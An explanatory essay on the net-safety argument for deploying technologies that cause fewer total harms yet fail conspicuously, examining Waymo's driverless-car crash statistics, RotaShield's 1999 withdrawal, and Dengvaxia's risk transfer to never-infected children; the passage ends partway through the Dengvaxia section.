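# Whether fewer total harms can justify deploying AI that fails in conspicuous ways

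## The argument that fewer total harms justify deployment

By November 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, was reporting 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That month California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*.

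Disagreements of this kind are older than driverless cars. A vaccine can prevent far more illness than it causes and still injure a few children who would otherwise have stayed well. An implanted heart device can keep most of its users alive and fail in some of them. The usual defence of such technologies is the net-safety argument, the claim that society should deploy a technology because it causes fewer total harms than what it replaces. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

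1. An existing practice causes a certain amount of harm.
2. The technology would do the same job with less harm in total.
3. If society does not deploy the technology, the existing practice and its harm continue.
4. Less total harm is reason enough to choose one option over another.
5. Therefore society should deploy the technology.

Evidence can confirm or refute premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 is a moral principle, and no crash statistic bears on it.

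The comparator is the existing practice that the technology has to outperform, which may be the average driver, a careful driver, the older treatment or nothing. The choice of comparator can determine whether the argument succeeds. The average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a self-driving car may drive better than average but still worse than a sober, attentive driver.

Opposition to a technology with a good overall record often starts with a salient failure. This is a harm that draws wide attention because it is vivid, it has a known victim, or a careful person would not have caused it. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver knocked the victim into its path. Zipper (2026) notes in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that a human driver would probably have stopped.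 That crash counts once in a table of injuries per mile, like any other crash.

The same drop in total deaths can include different numbers of new victims, people killed by a technology who would have lived without it. Suppose 100 people a year die without the technology and 30 die with it. If 25 of those 30 would have died anyway, the other 5 are new victims. The technology has then saved 75 people, for a net gain of 70. Safety records normally give only the totals, 100 and 30. Those totals would be the same with no new victims (70 people saved, 30 who would have died anyway) or with 30 new victims (all 100 saved, 30 others killed).

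There can be new victims even when nobody's risk has risen. If the technology lowers everyone's chance of dying from 100 to 30 in a million, some of those who die may still be people who would have lived without it. In a risk transfer, some people face more danger while total harm falls. This would happen if the 5 new victims were all, for example, night-time road workers, whose risk had risen while everyone else's fell.

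### RAND's case for not waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, estimated the harm caused by delaying the release of self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the comparison. For each future year, the model estimates road deaths with and without self-driving cars. A year's deaths are essentially the miles people drive times the human death rate, plus the miles self-driving cars drive times their death rate. The user must supply assumptions about how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly self-driving cars spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and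 later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model forecasts none of these, so its estimates depend on the user's guesses.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 such sets. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of them in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than average human driver | Nearly perfect |
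| Years until the cars cover 80% of US miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first cars on sale account for little of the difference of 520,000 lives, because they are 10% safer than average and cover a small share of all miles. Most of the gain comes from the assumption that the cars get safer as they drive more miles, so delaying their release also delays their improvement. In this scenario, the early-release cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before anyone could buy such a car under the strict rule.

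Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the full report's finding that the 10% rule saved more lives than either stricter rule in nearly all conditions in the short term and, over the long term, in every combination the researchers explored. Waiting saved about as many lives only if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

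Kalra told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. She therefore did not recommend releasing autonomous vehicles at the first sign of an advantage, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

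Nine years later, the assumption about learning looks weakest. Driverless cars did reach the American public in 2020, but as a Waymo taxi service in Phoenix rather than as cars for sale, and the service became much safer than human drivers while it was still very small. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types across driverless operators, cites a Waymo study that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles. Americans together drive that far in a little over a minute. In March 2026 Waymo reported driving four million miles a week, which was still only about one in every 15,000 miles driven in America. Supervised testing and simulation also contributed, but this is close to the condition that Kalra and Groves had set aside, in which the cars improve quickly without wide deployment.

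This weakens the reason for selling cars that are only 10% better, since a developer can apparently get well past that point with a small fleet. But holding back a system that has already achieved a large reduction in harm would do more harm than in the early years of RAND's scenario, because each human-driven mile the system replaces now prevents more harm.

Kalra's worry about backlash has partly come true, though the industry as a whole carried on. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) observe in *Rise of the machines* that the 2018 crash of an Uber test car and the 2023 Cruise crash were enough to damage public confidence and end those companies' programmes.

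### Measuring the claim

Only Waymo has both enough driverless miles and enough published data for outsiders to check premise 2 in any detail. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports these rates of crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
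|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

That is 841 fewer injury crashes and 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction comes from comparing about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death to the roughly 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact, regardless of fault, and classifies each one by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car.

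The human crash rate is harder to calculate. Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They weight the human data towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, they scale up the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

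That last adjustment favours Waymo by multiplying the police count by about 1.47. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries use no such correction.

The choice of city affects the estimated reduction more than the correction does. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and varies less than the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between Waymo's reported reductions of 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles therefore comes from the human benchmark.

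Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and restricts its published benchmark to surface streets. The 82% figure therefore excludes the freeways at issue in California's order and doesn't contradict the order's "imminent hazard" finding.

### What independent researchers find and dispute

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety research body. Federal rules long required driverless operators to report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers seldom report. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies between July 2021 and December 2024 to be at least possibly reportable.

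On that basis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas, over about 50 million miles. The reduction for injury crashes alone was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The smaller reduction in San Francisco may be partly because IIHS used human crash rates from the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busier streets its cars use.

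IIHS still had to get the mileage from Waymo, because no federal rule requires operators to publish it. Henry Liu, an engineer who leads the University of Michigan's transport research centre Mcity, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and lacked the raw data. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash list and mileage by location. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids needing mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix cannot be used to tell whether the overall crash rate is low.

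Liu also objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. This has limited force against the published comparison, since the human benchmark also excludes freeways, but it is a sound objection to applying the 82% figure to highways or to snow, which is rare in the cities in the data. Waymo also concedes that it cannot match its driving with the human benchmark by time of day.

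Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty between passengers, with no occupant to injure. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fall by the same 82%. Empty seats therefore don't explain the record. But someone who switches from a private car to a robotaxi also causes the empty miles. If each passenger mile requires two miles of driving, the injury rate per passenger mile doubles to about 1.34, which is still 64% below the human benchmark.

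Koopman also worries that cheap, pleasant rides will increase driving, so that deaths per person might not fall even if deaths per mile do. Waymo responds that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this understates the company's case. With an injury crash rate 82% lower, people who switched to its cars would have to travel more than five times as far before their injury crashes rose.

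Two more objections concern what the record measures. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety claims mean little without information about the remote staff who help the cars out of difficulty. An outside auditor has approved Waymo's remote-assistance programme, but the published rates describe cars and staff together, so they would be a poor guide to a larger fleet with fewer helpers per car. Bryan Reimer of MIT, whom Sataua interviewed, objects that today's cars may run different software from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Koopman would restart the count after each major update. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed near 80% from 7.1 million miles to 271 million, which is some evidence against a lasting decline in safety. But a pooled average would change only slowly after a bad software release.

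The choice of which drivers to compare with is also debatable. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the area because it wants to know how they affect the status quo. It has also studied a stricter benchmark, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but no crash rate exists for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Drivers of newer cars are a more practical comparison. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that Waymo summarises, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general human-driven population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Better equipment in the Waymo cars therefore explains little of the gap.

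None of these studies counts new victims, but the types of crash suggest where some might be found. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these made up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. Some of those collisions would have happened to any car in that spot, but others may have happened because a driverless car braked where a person would not have. The totals don't show how many were of each kind.

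### What the record can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that the same data are very weak evidence about the death rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate a given death rate. Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−nF) when F is small. If that chance is below 5%, n miles without a death are enough to rule out a death rate as high as F with 95% confidence. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the chance reaches 5% when nF is about 3, so after n miles with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n.

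In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on a fleet's death rate is about 3/n, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring that bound down to the 2013 rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, would take about 16 months.

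Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost at the threshold, but its record includes deaths. According to Zipper, its cars had been in two fatal crashes by January 2026, after about 127 million miles, and were not directly responsible for either. Each death raises the required distance, to about 435 million miles with one, 580 million with two and 710 million with three. Leaving out crashes that Waymo did not cause would be fair only if the human figure also left out crashes that the human driver did not cause, and the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

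Small counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two deaths and got about 64 million miles per death, worse than the American average of about 80 million. But two deaths in 127 million miles are compatible with any true rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that includes the human rate and rates several times lower or higher. The comparison is also uneven because the national figure counts the miles of every vehicle on the road, while Waymo's counts only its own miles, even when a fatal crash involves other vehicles.

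In one of the two crashes, in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed an occupant of one of them, which then bumped an empty Waymo. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that this crash accounts for a third of the statistical case in a study from Hunter College and the group Open Plans. The study put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers, a conclusion Miller rejects. If the case rests on three crashes, as his description implies, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

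The 95% fall in the combined category of serious injuries and deaths may not hold for deaths alone. The category has about three crashes, and two fatal ones are already known, so Waymo's ratio of deaths to injuries may differ from that of human drivers. Waymo offers indirect evidence about deaths. Its cars do not speed, and they have no driver who could be drunk. When its researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the car that started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other car. The company agrees that it has too few miles for a statistical finding on deaths alone. Koopman expects a clear comparison at around 2 billion miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%.

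The same arithmetic undermines RAND's 10% rule. Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that the 2017 comparison assumes the cars' safety is known exactly on the day of release. If a car were 10% safer than human drivers, with 0.98 deaths per 100 million miles, confirming that advantage at the usual 5% significance level by Kalra and Paddock's method would take about 22 billion miles, or a century at Waymo's pace. Because small improvements take far more miles to confirm than large ones, a regulator could not apply the rule to deaths until the cars were already in wide use.

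Developers can also offer evidence other than mileage. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025), objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its miles, when its developer will have gathered much evidence beforehand. Simulation can provide evidence about rare events. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, place a driving system in simulated traffic where dangerous encounters happen far more often than in real life, then weight the results to match real frequencies. In *Part II* (2026), they applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Another developer cannot use Waymo's record as evidence about its own system.

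Koopman and Wagner argue that, for deaths, only large-scale use can show whether a car achieves a positive risk balance, meaning less total harm than the human driving it replaces, but developers want to know this before large-scale use begins. Koopman and Wagner propose deploying on a reasonable expectation of safety, backed by testing and sound engineering, and then reducing the uncertainty by tracking near misses as well as crashes. They argue that a developer who suspects its cars are unacceptably dangerous must not wait for several fatal crashes before acting.

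## RotaShield, a vaccine withdrawn over a rare bowel obstruction

Vaccine regulators already work much as Koopman and Wagner propose for cars. They license a product on trial evidence, then monitor it for harms too rare to appear in the trials. Such monitoring led to the withdrawal of RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, 14 months after its approval.

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and infects nearly every child by age five. In the 1990s it sent more than 50,000 American children to hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. Worldwide it killed about half a million. In trials, the RotaShield vaccine prevented almost all hospital admissions for rotavirus. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed it on 31 August 1998, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it for all infants at two, four and six months.

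The trials had also turned up a possible side effect, intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. A radiologist can often push the bowel back with an enema of air or fluid, but some infants need surgery, and without prompt treatment the blockage can kill. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives the ordinary rate as 1 in 2,000 to 3,000 infants in their first year, usually with no known cause. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed it, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the manufacturer, Wyeth, listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible reaction, and CDC's advisers asked for monitoring.

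### From 15 reports to a withdrawal

The monitoring relied mainly on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports that doctors, parents and manufacturers choose or are required to submit. By 7 July 1999 it had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. Eight of the infants had needed surgery, one had lost 18 centimetres of bowel, and all had recovered.

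The number of reports alone was weak evidence that the vaccine caused obstructions. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (July 1999) estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses, and that 14 to 16 of them would have had an obstruction in the week after a dose by coincidence. VAERS had 12 such cases. But doctors don't report every case they see, and researchers later estimated that about half had gone unreported. Coincidental cases should also have been spread across all three doses, but 13 of the 15 reported cases followed the first. In the previous eight years, VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after all other vaccines combined.

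CDC then looked at two sources that did not depend on voluntary reports. At the health provider Kaiser Permanente in northern California, infants vaccinated in the past week had 5.7 times the intussusception rate of unvaccinated infants (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 50). Minnesota's records gave a similar rate for the week after vaccination, but the two estimates together rested on four infants.

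On 16 July CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November. It expected better data within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would leave few children exposed and do less harm than pausing most technologies would.

Two larger studies provided better data. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001), a case-control study, compared how many of 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 similar infants without it had recently had the vaccine. Infants were 37 times more likely to develop an obstruction three to seven days after the first dose. A second study followed 463,277 children in managed care organisations and found a 30-fold increase in risk over the same days.

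Those multiples apply to only five days. An infant's ordinary chance of intussusception in any five days is around 1 in 150,000, and 30 times that is about 1 in 5,000. The actual risk is somewhat lower because the condition is rarer at two months, when most infants get their first dose, than later in the first year. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) gives a range from the two studies of one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants.

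CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation on 22 October 1999, and Wyeth took the vaccine off the market.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

Not all studies found an effect that large. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) summarises a workshop that compared them. Researchers in New York saw no appreciable rise in intussusception after the vaccine arrived. A group at the National Institutes of Health, using hospital admissions from ten states, estimated one extra admission per 66,000 to 302,000 infants receiving a first dose. When the group added more states and used a lower figure for the number of infants vaccinated, its estimate rose to one in 13,500 to 31,500.

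These studies compared whole populations before and during the vaccine's use, but only about 13% of infants had received it. At that coverage, a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would raise total intussusception by only 3% or 4%, which is hard to detect when the rate fluctuates from year to year. The National Institutes of Health group found increases of 1% and 4% in its ten states, so its results contradict the case-control study less than they first appear to.

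The group also suggested that the vaccine may only have brought forward obstructions that the same infants would have had later. In that case, RotaShield would have caused few additional cases, and a count from the week after vaccination would greatly overstate the harm. Vaccinated infants should also have had fewer obstructions than others in the following months. In CDC's managed care study, their risk after three weeks was the same as other infants', which is evidence against the idea, though the numbers were small. The workshop's expert panel called the hypothesis unproven and settled on an estimate of about one extra case per 10,000 infants.

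### The sums for American infants

About four million children are born in the United States each year. At one or two extra bowel obstructions per 10,000 children, vaccinating all of them would cause 400 to 800 obstructions a year, compared with more than 50,000 hospital admissions for rotavirus.

A committee of the US National Academies later analyzed the decision in more detail, using what was known in late 1999. Its *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* assumes that three million infants a year get the vaccine, that the vaccine causes an obstruction in about one in 7,000 of them, and that 1.3% of those obstructions are fatal.

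| Cases per year | Without RotaShield | With RotaShield |
|---|---|---|
| Severe rotavirus illness | 55,000 | 17,900 |
| Obstructions caused by the vaccine | 0 | 420 |
| Deaths from rotavirus | 30 | 9.8 |
| Deaths from those obstructions | 0 | 5.5 |
| Total deaths | 30 | about 15 |

The vaccine prevents far more severe illness than it causes, with 88 cases prevented for each obstruction. The margin is smaller for deaths, at about 20 prevented and 5.5 caused, and it depends heavily on the assumed risk of obstruction and how often obstructions are fatal. CDC's first estimates of the risk were as high as 1 in 2,500. At that rate the vaccine would cause 1,200 obstructions and nearly 16 deaths, and most of the advantage in deaths would disappear. If only 0.3% of obstructions are fatal, the figure Peter and Myers report for developed countries, the committee's 420 obstructions would cause about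 one death.

CDC gives a different reason for the decision. Intussusception is serious, and the advisers believed oral rehydration, a drink of salts and sugar, could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in America. This means comparing the vaccine with the care American children could have had instead of the care they were getting. The 50,000 admissions and 20 to 40 deaths were happening even though oral rehydration already existed, and Peter and Myers note that Americans made relatively little use of it. Withdrawing the vaccine did not by itself increase that use.

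### The sums for poor countries

Suppose that 100 million infants in poorer countries had received RotaShield each year, and that one in 10,000 had developed an obstruction. Many of the families affected could not have reached a surgeon in time. If a quarter of the obstructions were fatal, the vaccine would have killed 2,500 infants a year. It would have prevented as many deaths as it caused if it had averted one in 200 of the half a million annual deaths from rotavirus.

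Even under harsher assumptions, the vaccine would have had to prevent only about 2% of rotavirus deaths to offset the deaths it caused. If it had caused one obstruction per 5,000 infants, with a fatality rate of 54%, the highest in the international studies that Peter and Myers cite, it would have killed 10,800 infants. Nobody knew how well RotaShield would work in the poorest countries, but its successors later prevented 50% to 64% of severe disease in trials in Africa and Asia.

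CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* (November 1999) acknowledges that the decision might not suit places with far more disease. Three months later, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting concluded that it would be unethical not to study rotavirus vaccines further.

The vaccine's prospects ended anyway. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that some developing countries were reluctant to test a product that had left the American market. A health minister who approved it could expect to be asked why local infants should receive a vaccine that American infants no longer did. According to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, Wyeth also stopped making RotaShield, so countries that wanted it could not buy it. Researchers later tested it in Ghana and South Africa on a changed schedule,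 but it never returned to routine use.

The bioethicist Charles Weijer called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in a country where rotavirus killed 1 child in 200. The Venezuelan researcher Irene Pérez-Schael agreed that inaction also does harm, in a letter published alongside one from Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata (2001), in *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine*. But she held politicians and health authorities in developing countries partly responsible, because she thought they had to weigh the risks and benefits for themselves.

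*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) considers the withdrawal prudent for the United States, but argues that not testing and using RotaShield elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths over a decade. That estimate is probably too high. If every poor country had adopted the vaccine at once and cut rotavirus deaths by 38%, the reduction predicted in a later model of its two successors, it would have saved about 190,000 lives a year, or just under two million in ten years. Real adoption would have been much slower. Bhan and Green found that by July 2011, five years after the successors began to reach the market, no low-income country had added either to its national programme, and cost was a major obstacle.

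### Whether the withdrawal was right

CDC's 2004 account compares the suspension to the removal of the Broad Street pump handle, which cut Londoners off from a source of cholera in 1854. The suspension was impressively fast, and nobody vaccinated after 16 July 1999 developed an obstruction from RotaShield. Unlike the contaminated water, though, RotaShield protected people against a disease, and the comparison leaves out the loss of that protection.

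A stronger defence of the withdrawal is that keeping RotaShield could have led parents to refuse measles or whooping cough vaccines, and more children might then have died than rotavirus was killing. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on committee transcripts and six interviews with former CDC officials and advisers, finds that worry about public confidence strongly shaped the outcome, at a time when several unrelated vaccine controversies were under way. This defence is also a net-safety argument, since it adds harms from other diseases to the count, but it rests on a guess about how parents would have reacted.

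At the workshop, the paediatrician Edgar Marcuse also listed options between universal use and withdrawal, including elective use and vaccination of high-risk groups only. Later analyses found that most of the extra obstructions had followed catch-up vaccination of older infants, and that doses before eight weeks of age carried no detectable extra risk, so an age limit might have removed much of the danger. The committee did not have that evidence in October 1999, and after the vaccine was withdrawn there was little chance to act on it.

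### The successors

The FDA required the next manufacturers to run trials large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's. MIT Technology Review reports that GSK considered stopping work on its vaccine, Rotarix, before paying for these trials. It continued partly because Rotarix used a human strain of the virus, while RotaShield was based on a monkey strain.

Rotarix and its rival, Merck's RotaTeq, each went through trials of more than 60,000 infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human–bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports that in the RotaTeq trial, 12 of 34,035 vaccinated infants had an intussusception within a year, against 15 of 34,003 who received a placebo. These results were reassuring only about large risks, because a vaccine that caused one extra case in 50,000 infants would have added less than one case on average in a group that size.

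Glass and Parashar, in *Rotavirus Vaccines* (2014), conclude from studies in several countries that both vaccines do cause intussusception, in about 1 to 5 infants per 100,000. In the United States, it took more than seven years of use to establish this. Policy makers kept the vaccines, which by then were preventing an estimated 53,000 American hospital admissions a year and causing 45 to 213 obstructions.

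*Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (Clark, Tate and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed estimate for poorer countries. Its model follows all children born in 135 low- and middle-income countries in one year, week by week, to the age of five. For each week, it reduces the expected rotavirus deaths according to how many children have had each dose and how much protection remains. It calculates the added obstructions by multiplying the normal rate at the age of vaccination by the extra relative risk in the three weeks after a dose.

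| Three-dose schedule | With age limits | Without age limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths averted | 62,000 | 74,000 |
| Intussusception deaths caused | 122 | 201 |
| Fully vaccinated infants per extra obstruction | 67,000 | 46,000 |

The uncertainty range is 77 to 550 for the 201 deaths caused and 59,000 to 100,000 for the 74,000 prevented. Even with pessimistic assumptions about access to hospital, the vaccines prevent 168 deaths for each one they cause. The harm may be smaller than estimated, because the two African studies used in the model found no significant increase in intussusception.

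The age limits required infants to get the first dose before 15 weeks and the last before 32 weeks. WHO dropped these limits from its recommended schedule in 2012 to reach children who come late for their vaccinations. In the model, dropping them saves about 12,000 more children but causes 79 more deaths. WHO knowingly accepted a higher rate of the bowel obstruction that had led to RotaShield's withdrawal, in exchange for fewer deaths overall. By 2020, more than 100 countries had rotavirus vaccines in their national programmes.

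This history suggests that public intolerance of vaccine injury isn't fixed. A committee withdrew its recommendation of RotaShield within months, partly because of a forecast of how the public would feel. The forecast may have been right, but nobody tested it, so it isn't clear that the public refused the vaccine.

The risk had fallen by the time officials accepted it, though perhaps not by much. The top of the range for the successor vaccines, five cases per 100,000, is half of RotaShield's rate. The benefits had also become visible. In 1999 few infants had been vaccinated and disease had declined little. By 2014 rotavirus admissions and emergency visits had dropped by more than 80% among immunised American children, and withdrawing the vaccines would have brought many of those hospital visits back. Even RotaShield's benefits would probably have outweighed its risks, according to a 2011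 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Bhan and Green cite.

At the 2001 workshop, David Salisbury of Britain's Department of Health asked what risk of intussusception the United States would have tolerated. American officials rejected a risk of about 1 in 10,000 with RotaShield after nine months of use, but accepted a risk of up to about 1 in 20,000 with later vaccines after seven years. These decisions give a rough answer, but they don't show whether officials would also have accepted RotaShield's risk if it had been discovered only after rotavirus hospitalizations had fallen sharply.

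## Dengvaxia, a vaccine that raised the risk for a minority

Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, raised the risk of severe illness in children who had never had dengue. A blood test could have identified most of these children in advance, whereas nobody could have known which infants RotaShield would harm. Dengvaxia still prevented far more severe illness than it caused, but it transferred risk from children who had already had dengue to those who had not.

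### How a vaccine could act as a first infection

Four related viruses, all carried by mosquitoes, cause dengue. *Dengue Dynamics and Vaccine Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in the Philippines* explains that recovering from one gives lifelong immunity to that virus but not to the other three. A first infection usually causes mild symptoms or none. Most severe dengue occurs during a second infection, by a different virus. Blood vessels can leak, and patients may bleed, go into shock or die. The leading explanation is that antibodies left from the first infection stick to the second virus without disabling it and help it enter the cells where it multiplies. Third and fourth infections carry little risk.

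Dengvaxia contains weakened live virus, and it seems to affect the immune system much as an infection without symptoms would. If so, its effect depends on how often a child has already had dengue:

| Infections before vaccination | Next infection without the vaccine | Next infection with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| None | First, usually mild | Acts like a second, highest risk |
| One | Second, highest risk | Acts like a third, low risk |
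| Two or more | Third or fourth, low risk | Low risk |

### Warnings before the campaign

The French drug company Sanofi tested Dengvaxia in two trials with more than 30,000 children aged 2 to 16 in ten countries. Among children aged nine and over, the vaccine cut severe dengue by 93% and hospital admissions for dengue by 81% in the first 25 months. In the third year, however, vaccinated children aged two to five were hospitalised with dengue more often than unvaccinated children of the same age. Sanofi therefore sought a licence only for people aged nine and over.

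That limit made sense if young age itself caused the added risk. But young children are also less likely to have had dengue, and if the lack of an earlier infection was the cause, never-infected older children were in danger too. The trials couldn't show which explanation was right, because researchers had taken blood before vaccination from only about 4,000 participants. Among the never-infected children under nine in this group, 5.2% of the vaccinated and 2.9% of the controls were hospitalized with dengue over about four years. Among those aged nine and over, the figures were 1.8% and 2.0%, which was reassuring but based on few children.

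WHO's vaccine advisers knew of the danger. *Deliberations of the SAGE working group*, by Wilder-Smith, Hombach and colleagues, reports that all eight modelling groups WHO had convened assumed that past infection, not age, explained the pattern. In April 2016 the advisers noted that there was little safety data on children aged nine and over who had never been infected, and WHO called for more. Scott Halstead, an American dengue researcher, had also argued early that year that the vaccine might be priming such children for severe disease.

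WHO nevertheless told countries to consider the vaccine where at least about 70% of the target age group had already had dengue, and advised against it below 50%. Judging from the models, a never-infected child in a place at or above the 70% level would very probably catch dengue twice anyway. The vaccine would then make the dangerous infection happen earlier, but wouldn't cause an extra one.

The Philippines began the first public dengue vaccination programme in April 2016, the same month as the advisers' recommendation and three months before WHO published its formal position. It aimed to vaccinate about a million schoolchildren in four regions, without testing them for past infection. The harm described in the warnings was theoretical, while the 93% reduction in severe disease had been measured. But WHO expected that resolving the doubt would take years of new studies, and a campaign this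 large would vaccinate many never-infected children before the results arrived.

### The reanalysis of November 2017

Researchers got the answer sooner than expected by testing stored blood. Every trial participant had given a sample a month after the third dose, but ordinary tests could not distinguish antibodies produced by the vaccine from those left by an infection. The researchers used a new test for antibodies to NS1, a protein that dengue viruses make. Sanofi had built Dengvaxia on a yellow fever vaccine virus, which makes a different NS1, so antibodies to the dengue version suggested a past infection. The test correctly classified 95% of previously infected children but only 69% of those never infected, so the researchers used statistical methods to allow for its errors.

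Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, give the results for children aged 9 to 16 over five years. Each figure below is a hazard ratio, roughly the risk for vaccinated children divided by the risk for unvaccinated ones, with its 95% confidence interval:

| | Hospital admission for dengue | Severe dengue |
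|---|---|---|
| Never infected | 1.41 (0.74 to 2.68) | 2.44 (0.47 to 12.56) |
| Previously infected | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.31) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.37) |

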